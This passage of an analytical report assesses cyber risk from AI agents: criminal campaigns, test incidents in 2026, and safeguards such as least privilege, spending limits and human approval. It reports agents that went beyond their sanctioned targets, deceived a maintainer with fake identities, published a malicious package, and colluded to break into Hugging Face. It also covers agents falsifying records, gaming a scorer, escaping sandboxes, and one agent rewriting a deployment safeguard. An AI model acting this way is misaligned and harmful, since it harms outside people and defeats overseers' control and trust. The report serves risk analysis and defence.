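The South Korean theft almost certainly fell far short of the threshold. If each person's stolen information cost $200 in fraud, notices and new cards, the total would be $13.4 million, just over 1% of the threshold. The harm from the espionage campaign is harder to estimate. A stolen chemical process or defence secret could be worth a great deal, but spies usually leave their victims' systems working.

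The ConnectWise campaign could have done the most damage. A medium-sized company could easily lose $444,000 if attackers destroyed both its data and its backups. If the attackers had got into all 2,250 organisations and destroyed what they found, the losses could have reached $1 billion. There is no public evidence that they did anything like this, and many of the sign-ins may have failed.

The FBI describes a variety of attackers, so it would be wrong to compare the total losses from all ARTEX attacks with the threshold.

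Much larger losses and disruptions occurred in the same months, including the $6.3 billion Binance theft, but nobody has shown that AI agents caused them. In mid-November, within days of the first FBI notice, Microsoft 365 failed, American flights stopped for hours and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that no evidence connected these outages to the tool and that some had ordinary technical causes. Hackers did attack the websites of at least 178 organisations that week through a shared supplier, but officials had not said that AI was involved.

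### Would more and faster attacks be enough?

CISA says these tools do not change the tactics attackers use or the flaws they target. In the post that Martin reported, the NCSC likewise said that none of the weaknesses were new, that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

At least one case may not fit this description. According to Greig, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers breaking into universities in Asia appeared to have used Cairn to discover a zero-day. That would be less surprising given that GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws in laboratory tests. If more attackers start using models that capable, "nothing new" may soon be inaccurate.

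Officials are also concerned about familiar attacks. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. The NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the headline of its *Cyber chief* (2026). The main disagreement is over whether many more ordinary attacks would lead to an exceptional one.

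Suppose one break-in in 100,000 causes $1 billion in losses. If the number of break-ins doubles and the new ones are just as likely to cause a loss that large, billion-dollar losses will also become twice as common. But ARTEX seems to add mostly attacks on neglected systems, where there is less to lose. If the new break-ins are only a tenth as likely to cause a billion-dollar loss, doubling the total would make such losses 10% more common.

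This calculation treats attacks as separate events, but the argument that speed and number matter is stronger for a single campaign against many connected victims. Suppose attackers compromise a supplier and gain a route into 2,250 of its customers. If each customer takes a skilled person three hours, one person would need 6,750 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, and defenders would discover the problem long before then. With enough computing power, copies of an agent could attack all 2,250 customers in one night. No individual attack would involve anything new, but most human teams could not achieve the combined result. A self-spreading program like NotPetya can be even faster, but it repeats what its makers wrote, while an agent can adjust to each network.

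The advantage attackers gain from speed depends on the defenders. ARTEX is noisy, so it often sets off alarms, but the November notice warns that the attack may be over before anyone can organise a response. The FBI therefore wants victims to cut off stolen credentials and infected machines automatically. According to Martin, the NCSC has warned that future tools may be quieter. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

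Some planners already take seriously the possibility of an attack on several sectors at once. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that the government prepare a physical operations centre, because officials may not be able to rely on digital communications during such an attack. The recommendation is sensible, but it isn't evidence that such an attack is likely.

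### What the public record misses

Victims often have good reasons to keep quiet. A bank that admits to a break-in may lose customers, and a company that pays a ransom may not want other gangs to know. Developers can see misuse of their own services, but they choose which cases to publish and generally can't see how people use models run on private computers. Public cases therefore over-represent Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, whose makers look for misuse, and conspicuous tools like ARTEX, which investigators can recognise.

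These gaps mostly hide attacks that use AI, but the current attention to AI can also lead people to attribute conventional attacks to it. The FBI lists fast decisions and quick changes after failed requests among the signs of an AI agent, but a well-written conventional program can show some of the same signs. Greig lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Justice and others alongside CISA's alert, but doesn't show that AI played a part in each one.

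Large companies usually have to tell their investors about a billion-dollar loss, so it would be much harder to hide than an ordinary break-in. But the victim might not know, or not say, that the attackers used AI. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that AI-driven attacks of this size are not yet common, but much weaker evidence that none has happened.

The attackers' motives may also have limited the damage. Thieves want money, and causing a national emergency brings far more police attention. Spies generally want to keep their access. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile groups' goals fundamentally. But some of those groups already want to do damage, as NotPetya's makers did, and others can cause enormous losses unintentionally, as the criminals who attacked Change Healthcare did. Tools like ARTEX also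 reduce the skill an attack requires, which makes attacks possible for people who are more reckless or who don't understand what the system they are attacking does.

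## When AI agents attack systems nobody told them to attack

An agent can also attack a system without anyone wanting it to. In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents they were testing had targeted real people or companies, mostly to pass a test. Nobody directed these attacks, so the direction premise can hold without a criminal. None of the attacks came close to causing large-scale harm.

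### What counts as an unsanctioned action

Unsanctioned actions are harmful steps that nobody asked for or approved, and they differ from both misuse and accidents. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its website, and the agent deletes the customer database. The deletion is misuse if a thief hijacked the agent and ordered it, and an accident if the agent ran an approved clean-up program with an unnoticed bug. It is an unsanctioned action if the agent worked out that the site would run faster without the database and got around a block on deleting it.

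An agent could do all of this without intending harm. If it were only trying to make the site fast, it would stop once the site was fast, unlike an agent trying to hurt the company, which would look for more to destroy.

Real cases can be only partly unsanctioned. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token nobody had given it for that job, which was unsanctioned, but the backups were lost largely by accident, because of how the cloud provider's system worked. The summer's disclosures are also less clear-cut than the website example because they all come from hacking tests. People had told the agents to attack certain targets, so only the attacks on others were unsanctioned.

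### An attempt to deceive a software maintainer

In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, an agent took harmful action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). AISI counted 19 harmful actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a single agent, so they are not independent of one another.

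That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files, some of which contained harmful code, and planted instructions where other people's AI coding tools might pick them up, a technique called prompt injection.

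The agents also helped one another. One agent left public notes offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found them and used the accounts it had left behind.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. AISI admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant. Nobody had told the agents either to deceive people or not to.

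### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of past hacking tests and found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting 10 to 34 hours. An outside company had built all the tests. The instructions gave the model a fictional target to hack and said it had no internet access, but it did, because someone had misconfigured the system.

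Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious case. It read that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a software package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It had trouble opening an account, and at one point it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published three versions of the package, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software automatically. One computer leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the live database of the company that owned it. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

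In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target and then found a real company with almost the same name. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read private chats and deleted an account. When the test shut down an internal research model's target after 24 hours, the model went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.

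In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to give up, but the command for giving up did not work, so it tried seven more times. It also broke into an outside organisation's computer, took administrative control and read one person's private information.

The three incidents in the first search involved six of about 141,000 runs. That fraction is a poor guide to how models behave when they have internet access, because the search covered runs in which Claude might have had access, whether or not it did.

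### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's case was much larger. In the second week of July, the company started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Agents also got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face.

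Hugging Face later recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the agents took over four and a half days, including about two and a half days inside its own systems. No person directed the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained credentials for production systems, and copied four private code repositories. They also read some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The Decoder reports that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

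Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, an alarm led its staff to agents probing its internal network during an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when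 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

METR found that the agents were looking more for how the test was scored than for its answers, contrary to early accounts. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would go through their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them attacked a company to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

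### Were the tests to blame?

One reading of these incidents is that the tests were badly designed. Testers told models to hack, switched off the safeguards, and in many cases set tasks that nobody could complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that there was no permitted solution. Several of Anthropic's models wrote that everything they touched was part of the exercise, which was reasonable to think because they had been told there was no internet access.

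Some of Anthropic's follow-up experiments support this reading. Its researchers took the original transcripts, changed a detail, and let the model continue. When they gave the internal research model a working way to abandon the task, it quit every time within a few turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. It went on to access the company's site in about 69% of unmodified re-runs. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of that access was only reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

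The experiments on Mythos 5 were much less reassuring, and they changed Anthropic's mind. In July, the company had described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these re-runs, up from about 11% without the signs, but it carried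 on in about 45% of re-runs with or without them. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

The model also became less likely to acknowledge that it might be affecting real systems as the evidence for this grew, which looks suspicious. When researchers paused the transcript soon after the model had settled on its plan and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it answered that they might up to 88% of the time. Later in the run, this fell to nearly zero. A reminder to stay within the permitted targets stopped the model in 90% of re-runs if it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

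Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic also describes all its models' conduct as reckless to some degree. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of having stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

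Belief in a simulation is an even weaker excuse for OpenAI's agents. METR found that the agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, and joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help other agents. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained a faked result, though all the fakes METR found were small trials. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

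METR's review has limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read it. They noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the review's scope and could remove confidential information before publication. But the main findings, such as the messages between agents and the number of agents that joined in, rest on records that are hard to explain innocently.

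The bad tests gave the agents the opportunity and a motive to cheat, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 spent hours trying to publish malicious software after seeing signs that the internet was real. Even if a model sincerely thought it was in a simulation, the damage is the same. An agent that can convince itself of that when a task gets difficult could do so in an ordinary job too.

None of this is evidence that the models wanted to hurt anyone. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide evidence in its four incidents. The AISI and OpenAI cases did involve concealment, but it served the assigned task.

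### Why persistent models are prone to this

Developers want agents that keep trying, because an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use. OpenAI had trained an internal model, which it never intended to release, to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack to that model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

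Commercial considerations can push in the same direction, as with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions of the model. The first practised on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded only accepting failure. The second was trained without those tasks and also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. Anthropic released the second version, which staff found much more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. The company now thinks that removing the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

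The model may also have learned during training to excuse its actions by telling itself that its surroundings aren't real. Many training tasks take place on imitation websites, where actions have no real consequences. In one, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket, had no card of its own, and used a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in a sandbox, but a model that learns to reason this way in thousands of simulations may do the same on real systems. Anthropic found this kind of justification in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, and it became less common as training went on, so it is at most part of the explanation.

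### How often newer models do it

Developers have since tested newer models in situations modelled on the incidents. OpenAI gave its models very hard ExploitGym problems and planted an easier flag in an off-limits system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results and those of a test that AISI built around fake open-source projects. In the autumn, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covered Anthropic's latest results, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) compared how often different developers' models cheat.

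| Test | What counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Off-limits flag (OpenAI) | Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| Simulated open-source projects, by AISI (OpenAI) | Attacking targets outside the exercise | GPT-6 Astra: 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access |
| Hacking task with no permitted solution (Anthropic) | At least one severely harmful action | Mythos 5 82%, Mythos 5.1 33%, Opus 5 31% |
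| Coding jobs that the sandbox made impossible (Anthropic) | Trying to get out of the sandbox | Mythos 5 59%, Opus 5 15%, Mythos 5.1 0% |
| Deliberately weakened sandbox (Help Net Security) | Using credentials or files from outside it | Mythos 5 39%, Mythos 5.2 3.1% |
| 25 scenarios (Gray Swan) | Cheating on the task | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

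The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic clearly did better than the ones involved in the incidents. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol varies a little, and is 55.4% in the system card at the model's maximum reasoning effort, but Astra's was zero there too. Mythos 5 tried to break out even during the coding jobs, which had nothing to do with hacking. This suggests that being told to attack something was not the only cause of its behaviour.

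Improvement at two companies doesn't mean the problem is going away everywhere. In Gray Swan's results, the worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and one Google model cheated eight times as often as another. Most cheating is also far less serious than breaking into a company, so these rates don't show how often Grok 4.7 would attack a system nobody told it to attack.

A score of zero for misbehavior in one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. GPT-6 Astra never went after the off-limits flag but attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's first set of runs, sometimes inventing false identities as Mythos 5 had done. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply. Mythos 5 scored zero in another of Anthropic's tests, a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, even though it had attacked real systems twice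 that summer.

For ordinary work, the best figures come from a simulation in which OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real tasks from its own programmers. OpenAI looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or turning off monitoring. Its monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%). At Astra's rate, a company that gave agents a million such tasks could expect about 630 serious unsanctioned actions, though few would resemble the attack on Hugging Face.

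### When a model suspects a test

All these figures come from tests or simulations, and models increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

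A simple calculation shows why. Let *s* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *a* its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. The test measures

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In real use, a model should have much less reason to suspect a test, so *b* is the rate that matters. As an illustration, suppose that *s* was 96% in the test where Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1%, although the two figures come from different tests. The 3.1% score would then be consistent with any *b* from zero, if the model misbehaved only when it was suspicious, to about 78% (3.1% ÷ 4%), if it behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious.

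A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better, but it may also do damage because it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model had described the situation as fake in some way in every run where it took a severely harmful action. Since the situation was in fact fake, the test can't distinguish a model that is harmless outside simulations from one that would also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

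OpenAI's simulation of programming work suffers less from this problem. Astra showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of those tasks. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra really is better behaved, but it depends on the models writing their suspicions down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears in its written reasoning than earlier models had.

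### The same conduct in a hospital or a payment system

The known damage from the summer's attacks was modest, partly because of who the victims were. People's lives don't depend on Hugging Face from hour to hour, and the machines that installed Mythos 5's package seem to have been set up specifically to catch malicious software.

If Opus 4.7 had mistaken a hospital for its target, reading private messages would have breached patients' confidentiality, and deleting one record could have endangered one patient. An agent could harm more people by overloading a system. Agents did this to OpenAI's internal service on 4 July, with no sign that they meant to. If a hospital's system were overloaded, doctors might lose access to test results for a day. Some patients could die, but judging by the toll of past ransomware attacks, one outage at one hospital would very probably fall short of the threshold.

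The agents that attacked Hugging Face had enough control to wreck much of what they reached. The same control at a shared supplier like Change Healthcare could have caused large-scale harm. But the criminals who attacked Change Healthcare had a reason to disrupt its business, because they wanted a ransom. OpenAI's agents were trying to get information about a scorer, and destroying Hugging Face's data would not have provided it.

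The main limit on the harm from unsanctioned actions is probably that an agent trying only to finish its task takes only what the task requires. It would cause a disaster only if a step towards finishing the task were disastrous. Mythos 5, for example, looked for money to pay for a phone number. An agent that behaved the same way inside a bank might well take money that isn't its own, but it would have little reason to take $1 billion. In OpenAI's deliberately tricky workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions 6.8% of the time, or 4.3% when it had instructions on when to ask for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 38.0% and 7.4%.

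In a payment system, the greater danger may be that an agent removes checks to get its work done. One of the serious flags in OpenAI's simulation involved a user who wanted emergency changes put live from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed only the main version of the code to go live, so Astra rewrote the safeguard to make an exception and tried to continue. At most companies this might break a website for an afternoon, but it could ruin a trading firm. If the firm lost money as fast as Knight Capital did in 2012, its losses would pass $1 billion after about 98 minutes. For that to happen, the agent would need permission to change live trading software, the change would have to contain a costly fault, and both the automatic brakes and the staff would have to fail to stop it for more than an hour and a half. That combination is unlikely, but it doesn't require the agent to be malicious or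 especially good at hacking.

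## How organisations limit what an agent can reach and do

The fifth premise, that safeguards would fail, is easiest to test where an organisation has itself given an agent access. The organisation can limit what its own agents can do, but not what criminals' agents attempt.

Suppose a company wants to stop an agent from deleting its customer records. It could give the agent a database credential that doesn't permit deletions, which makes deletion impossible. It could tell the agent not to delete anything, or have a second model check every command, which makes deletion unlikely. Or it could log the agent's actions, which only lets the company discover a deletion afterwards.

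An instruction doesn't block an agent from acting, though people easily assume it does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Formal bans can also fail. Yan built software that uses a model to sort an agent's tools by what they do, so that a user can forbid, say, all deletions. In a simulation, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that such bans should have blocked.

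A barrier meant to make an action impossible can still fail if the software that enforces it has a flaw. OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to keep its agents off the internet, but in July 2026 they got out through the server that supplied their software packages.

### The main measures

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: the agent gets only the rights its job needs | Damage through rights nobody meant it to use | Someone must work out the rights and keep them up to date | Makes actions impossible |
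| Short-lived credentials: each covers one task and soon expires | Later use of a stolen copy | A service to issue them, which stops all work if it fails | Makes actions impossible after expiry |
| Restricted outbound connections: the agent can contact only approved addresses | Leaking data, or attacking outsiders | Blocked downloads and requests for exceptions | Makes actions impossible, barring flaws |
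| Separated networks | Moving from one system to the next | Duplicate equipment, and slower work across the boundary | Makes actions impossible, barring flaws |
| Spending and rate limits | Very large or very fast losses | Delays to large but legitimate jobs | Makes losses above the limit impossible |
| Human approval of irreversible steps | Whatever the approver notices | Staff time and waiting | Makes actions less likely |
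| Automatic isolation: software cancels credentials or disconnects machines after an alarm | The rest of an attack | Outages caused by false alarms | Makes further damage less likely |
| Logging | Nothing by itself | Storage, and people or software to read the logs | Reveals actions afterwards |

Logs are useful only if the agent can't change them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify the records of their work, but according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

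The FBI's advice to isolate systems automatically and review afterwards makes sense for an office laptop. It is riskier for a hospital's records or a water plant's controllers, where a false alarm could cause the kind of outage the measure is meant to prevent.

### Keeping a fooled model from making a payment

In its December 2026 notice, the FBI also advised that any agent that reads emails, suppliers' invoices or customers' requests must be "architecturally barred" from starting payments, changing records or altering settings without a person's approval.

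The important word is "architecturally". The bar belongs in the software around the model, so it still works when the model believes a lie. An attack on an agent set up this way might go as follows:

1. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text, which tells the agent that a supplier has a new bank account and needs $18,000 today.
2. The model falls for it and writes a request to pay.
3. The harness has no payment tool, and the agent's credential doesn't allow payments. The request can only join a queue of drafts.
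4. An employee looks at the draft. Only the employee's own credential can release the money.

The prompt injection has succeeded completely, but it has produced only a false draft. The measure is therefore worth having even if models become very good at resisting injections, because it works without anyone knowing how often the models fail.

A fraudster who manipulates an agent can still fool the employee who approves its payments. If the approval screen shows the agent's summary, the fraudster may in effect have written it. A safer screen would compare the payment's bank details with the company's own supplier records and highlight any difference. The employee could then ring the supplier on a number already on file. Criminals were tricking accounts staff with false bank details long before AI agents existed, so an approval step may not add much if the employee has no independent information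 to check against.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturer has $20 million in the bank and can borrow another $10 million at short notice. An agent reads emailed invoices and pays about 60 a day, worth $150,000 in total. Staff compare the bank statement with the company's orders every Friday evening. In the worst case, a prompt injection takes over the agent on Monday morning and the company never recovers the money the agent sends.

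Each row of the table keeps the limits above it and adds one more.

| Limit added | What the hijacked agent can still do | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None: the agent has full rights | Borrow the maximum and send everything to anyone | $30 million |
| Least privilege: it can pay, but not borrow or change settings | Empty the account | $20 million |
| Spending limit: the bank refuses more than $200,000 a day | Pay out the limit for five days, until Friday's check | $1 million |
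| Automatic isolation: a program compares payments with orders every night and cancels the agent's credential if they don't match | Pay out the limit for one day | $200,000 |
| Fixed payees: registered suppliers only, up to $20,000 each per day | Overpay real suppliers | $200,000, or $20,000 if only one supplier keeps the money |
| Human approval: an employee releases every payment over $500, and the bank refuses more than 20 smaller ones a day | Make 20 small payments | $10,000 |

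Least privilege has to come first, even though it saves less than the spending limit, because an agent with full rights could raise its own limit or register a new supplier.

The first three limits cut the worst loss by more than 99%, and none of them depends on an employee noticing anything during the attack. Human approval reduces the worst loss to $10,000 only if the employee rejects every false payment. If the employee approves everything, the worst loss is still $200,000.

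Short-lived credentials don't appear in the table because they wouldn't lower any of these figures. A hijacked agent keeps receiving new ones as long as it is still doing its job. They help if someone copies a credential, because a permanent one could still be used months after the company had fixed its agent. Restricting outbound connections wouldn't lower the figures either, but it could stop the agent from sending the company's prices to a competitor.

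The same arithmetic works for much larger companies. A company that has $5 billion in the bank and normally pays out $100 million a day could limit its agent to $130 million a day. With a nightly check, the worst loss would be far below $1 billion. Spending limits help much less at institutions such as central banks, where single payments are enormous.

Rate limits can also reduce harm that isn't financial. A company that updates millions of computers can send each update to 1% of them first and wait before sending it to the rest. If CrowdStrike had done this in 2024 and stopped when the first machines crashed, its faulty update would have affected about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

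### How carefully people check what they approve

The largest experiment on approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent that repeatedly asked for permission, and replaced one of the requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command came early in a session to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, a decline known as approval fatigue.

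Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic wanted to justify making that reviewer the default, and the testers had less reason to be careful than they would with their own work, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain fully.

Using both checks can help much less than expected, because the commands that get past a model may also look harmless to a person. In this experiment, the human testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model reviewer let through. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's.

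People did much better in Yan's study, in which 113 participants with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these unrequested actions. In another group, a model singled out all seven for approval, and participants still approved 46% of them.

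A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "never", and then usually said yes when the agent asked. The study is small, and some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, most people let the agent ring the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but harmless.

Much of the difference between 13.6% and 60% is probably due to what the two groups saw. Yan's participants read plain descriptions that included the amount or the recipient, and questionable actions came up often. Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command among many routine ones. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting. They seem to pay attention when they understand and care about what they are being asked.

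*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak review by the user contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a one-line command to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in the script.

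Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipped the check when they were in a hurry. Even when a user refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing.

Apollo Research tested the automatic reviewer with synthetic examples designed to get past it, and the reviewer missed 7% even after improvements. It did better against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none worked on the three Claude models it tested with the reviewer switched on. If the 72 attacks were independent of each other, the true success rate is very probably below about 4%. Counting all 720 attempts would lower that limit to about 0.4%, but repeats of the same attack are not independent. Willison, a developer who had predicted a disaster with coding agents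 in 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

All this suggests using human approval sparingly and not relying on it to prevent the largest losses. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents mostly rely on repeated requests to the user, or on a model whose decisions the user can hardly influence. Researchers have proposed many systems that enforce fixed permissions instead.

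### What stopped the agents in the summer of 2026

In the summer's test incidents, alert people often provided the protection that technical barriers should have. The maintainer refused the malicious code from AISI's agent, and AISI also credits a member of the public who became suspicious of some code and opened it in an isolated environment.

Some technical measures worked. PyPI's security software automatically removed the package that Mythos 5 had published. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to get online, but the agent then bypassed them through the package server.

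Logging was slow to reveal what agents had done. AISI noticed its agents' behaviour after three days, and OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, 11 days after agents in that month's tests had got online. Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest case. When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two affected organisations it had managed to contact had detected the break-in.

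A quick alarm isn't enough either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff correctly identified the problem behind the 27 June alarm but let the test continue.

All three organisations have since changed their rules. Anthropic describes its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and AISI confirms in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it has made the changes it promised.

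| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber tests had open internet access, and no monitor watched them as they ran | Staff must justify internet access, and a monitor can flag or block actions during a test |
| OpenAI | Many agents shared one credential for the package server, and a test continued unless staff decided to stop it | High-risk agents have no route to the internet and sit behind two separate layers of network controls. Staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false |
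| Anthropic | It relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly, and reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards | Tests have no internet access by default, and keys stay outside the sandbox. A classifier blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule may be the most valuable change, because it reverses the default when nobody is sure. Under that rule, staff would probably have paused the test on 27 June. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is easier to catch an attack after seeing what it looked like.

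AISI made a more basic change by adding network restrictions. Its agents had previously run without any, which surprised Willison. AISI paused its riskiest tests while it made the change, with help from the NCSC, and resumed most of its work around the start of October.

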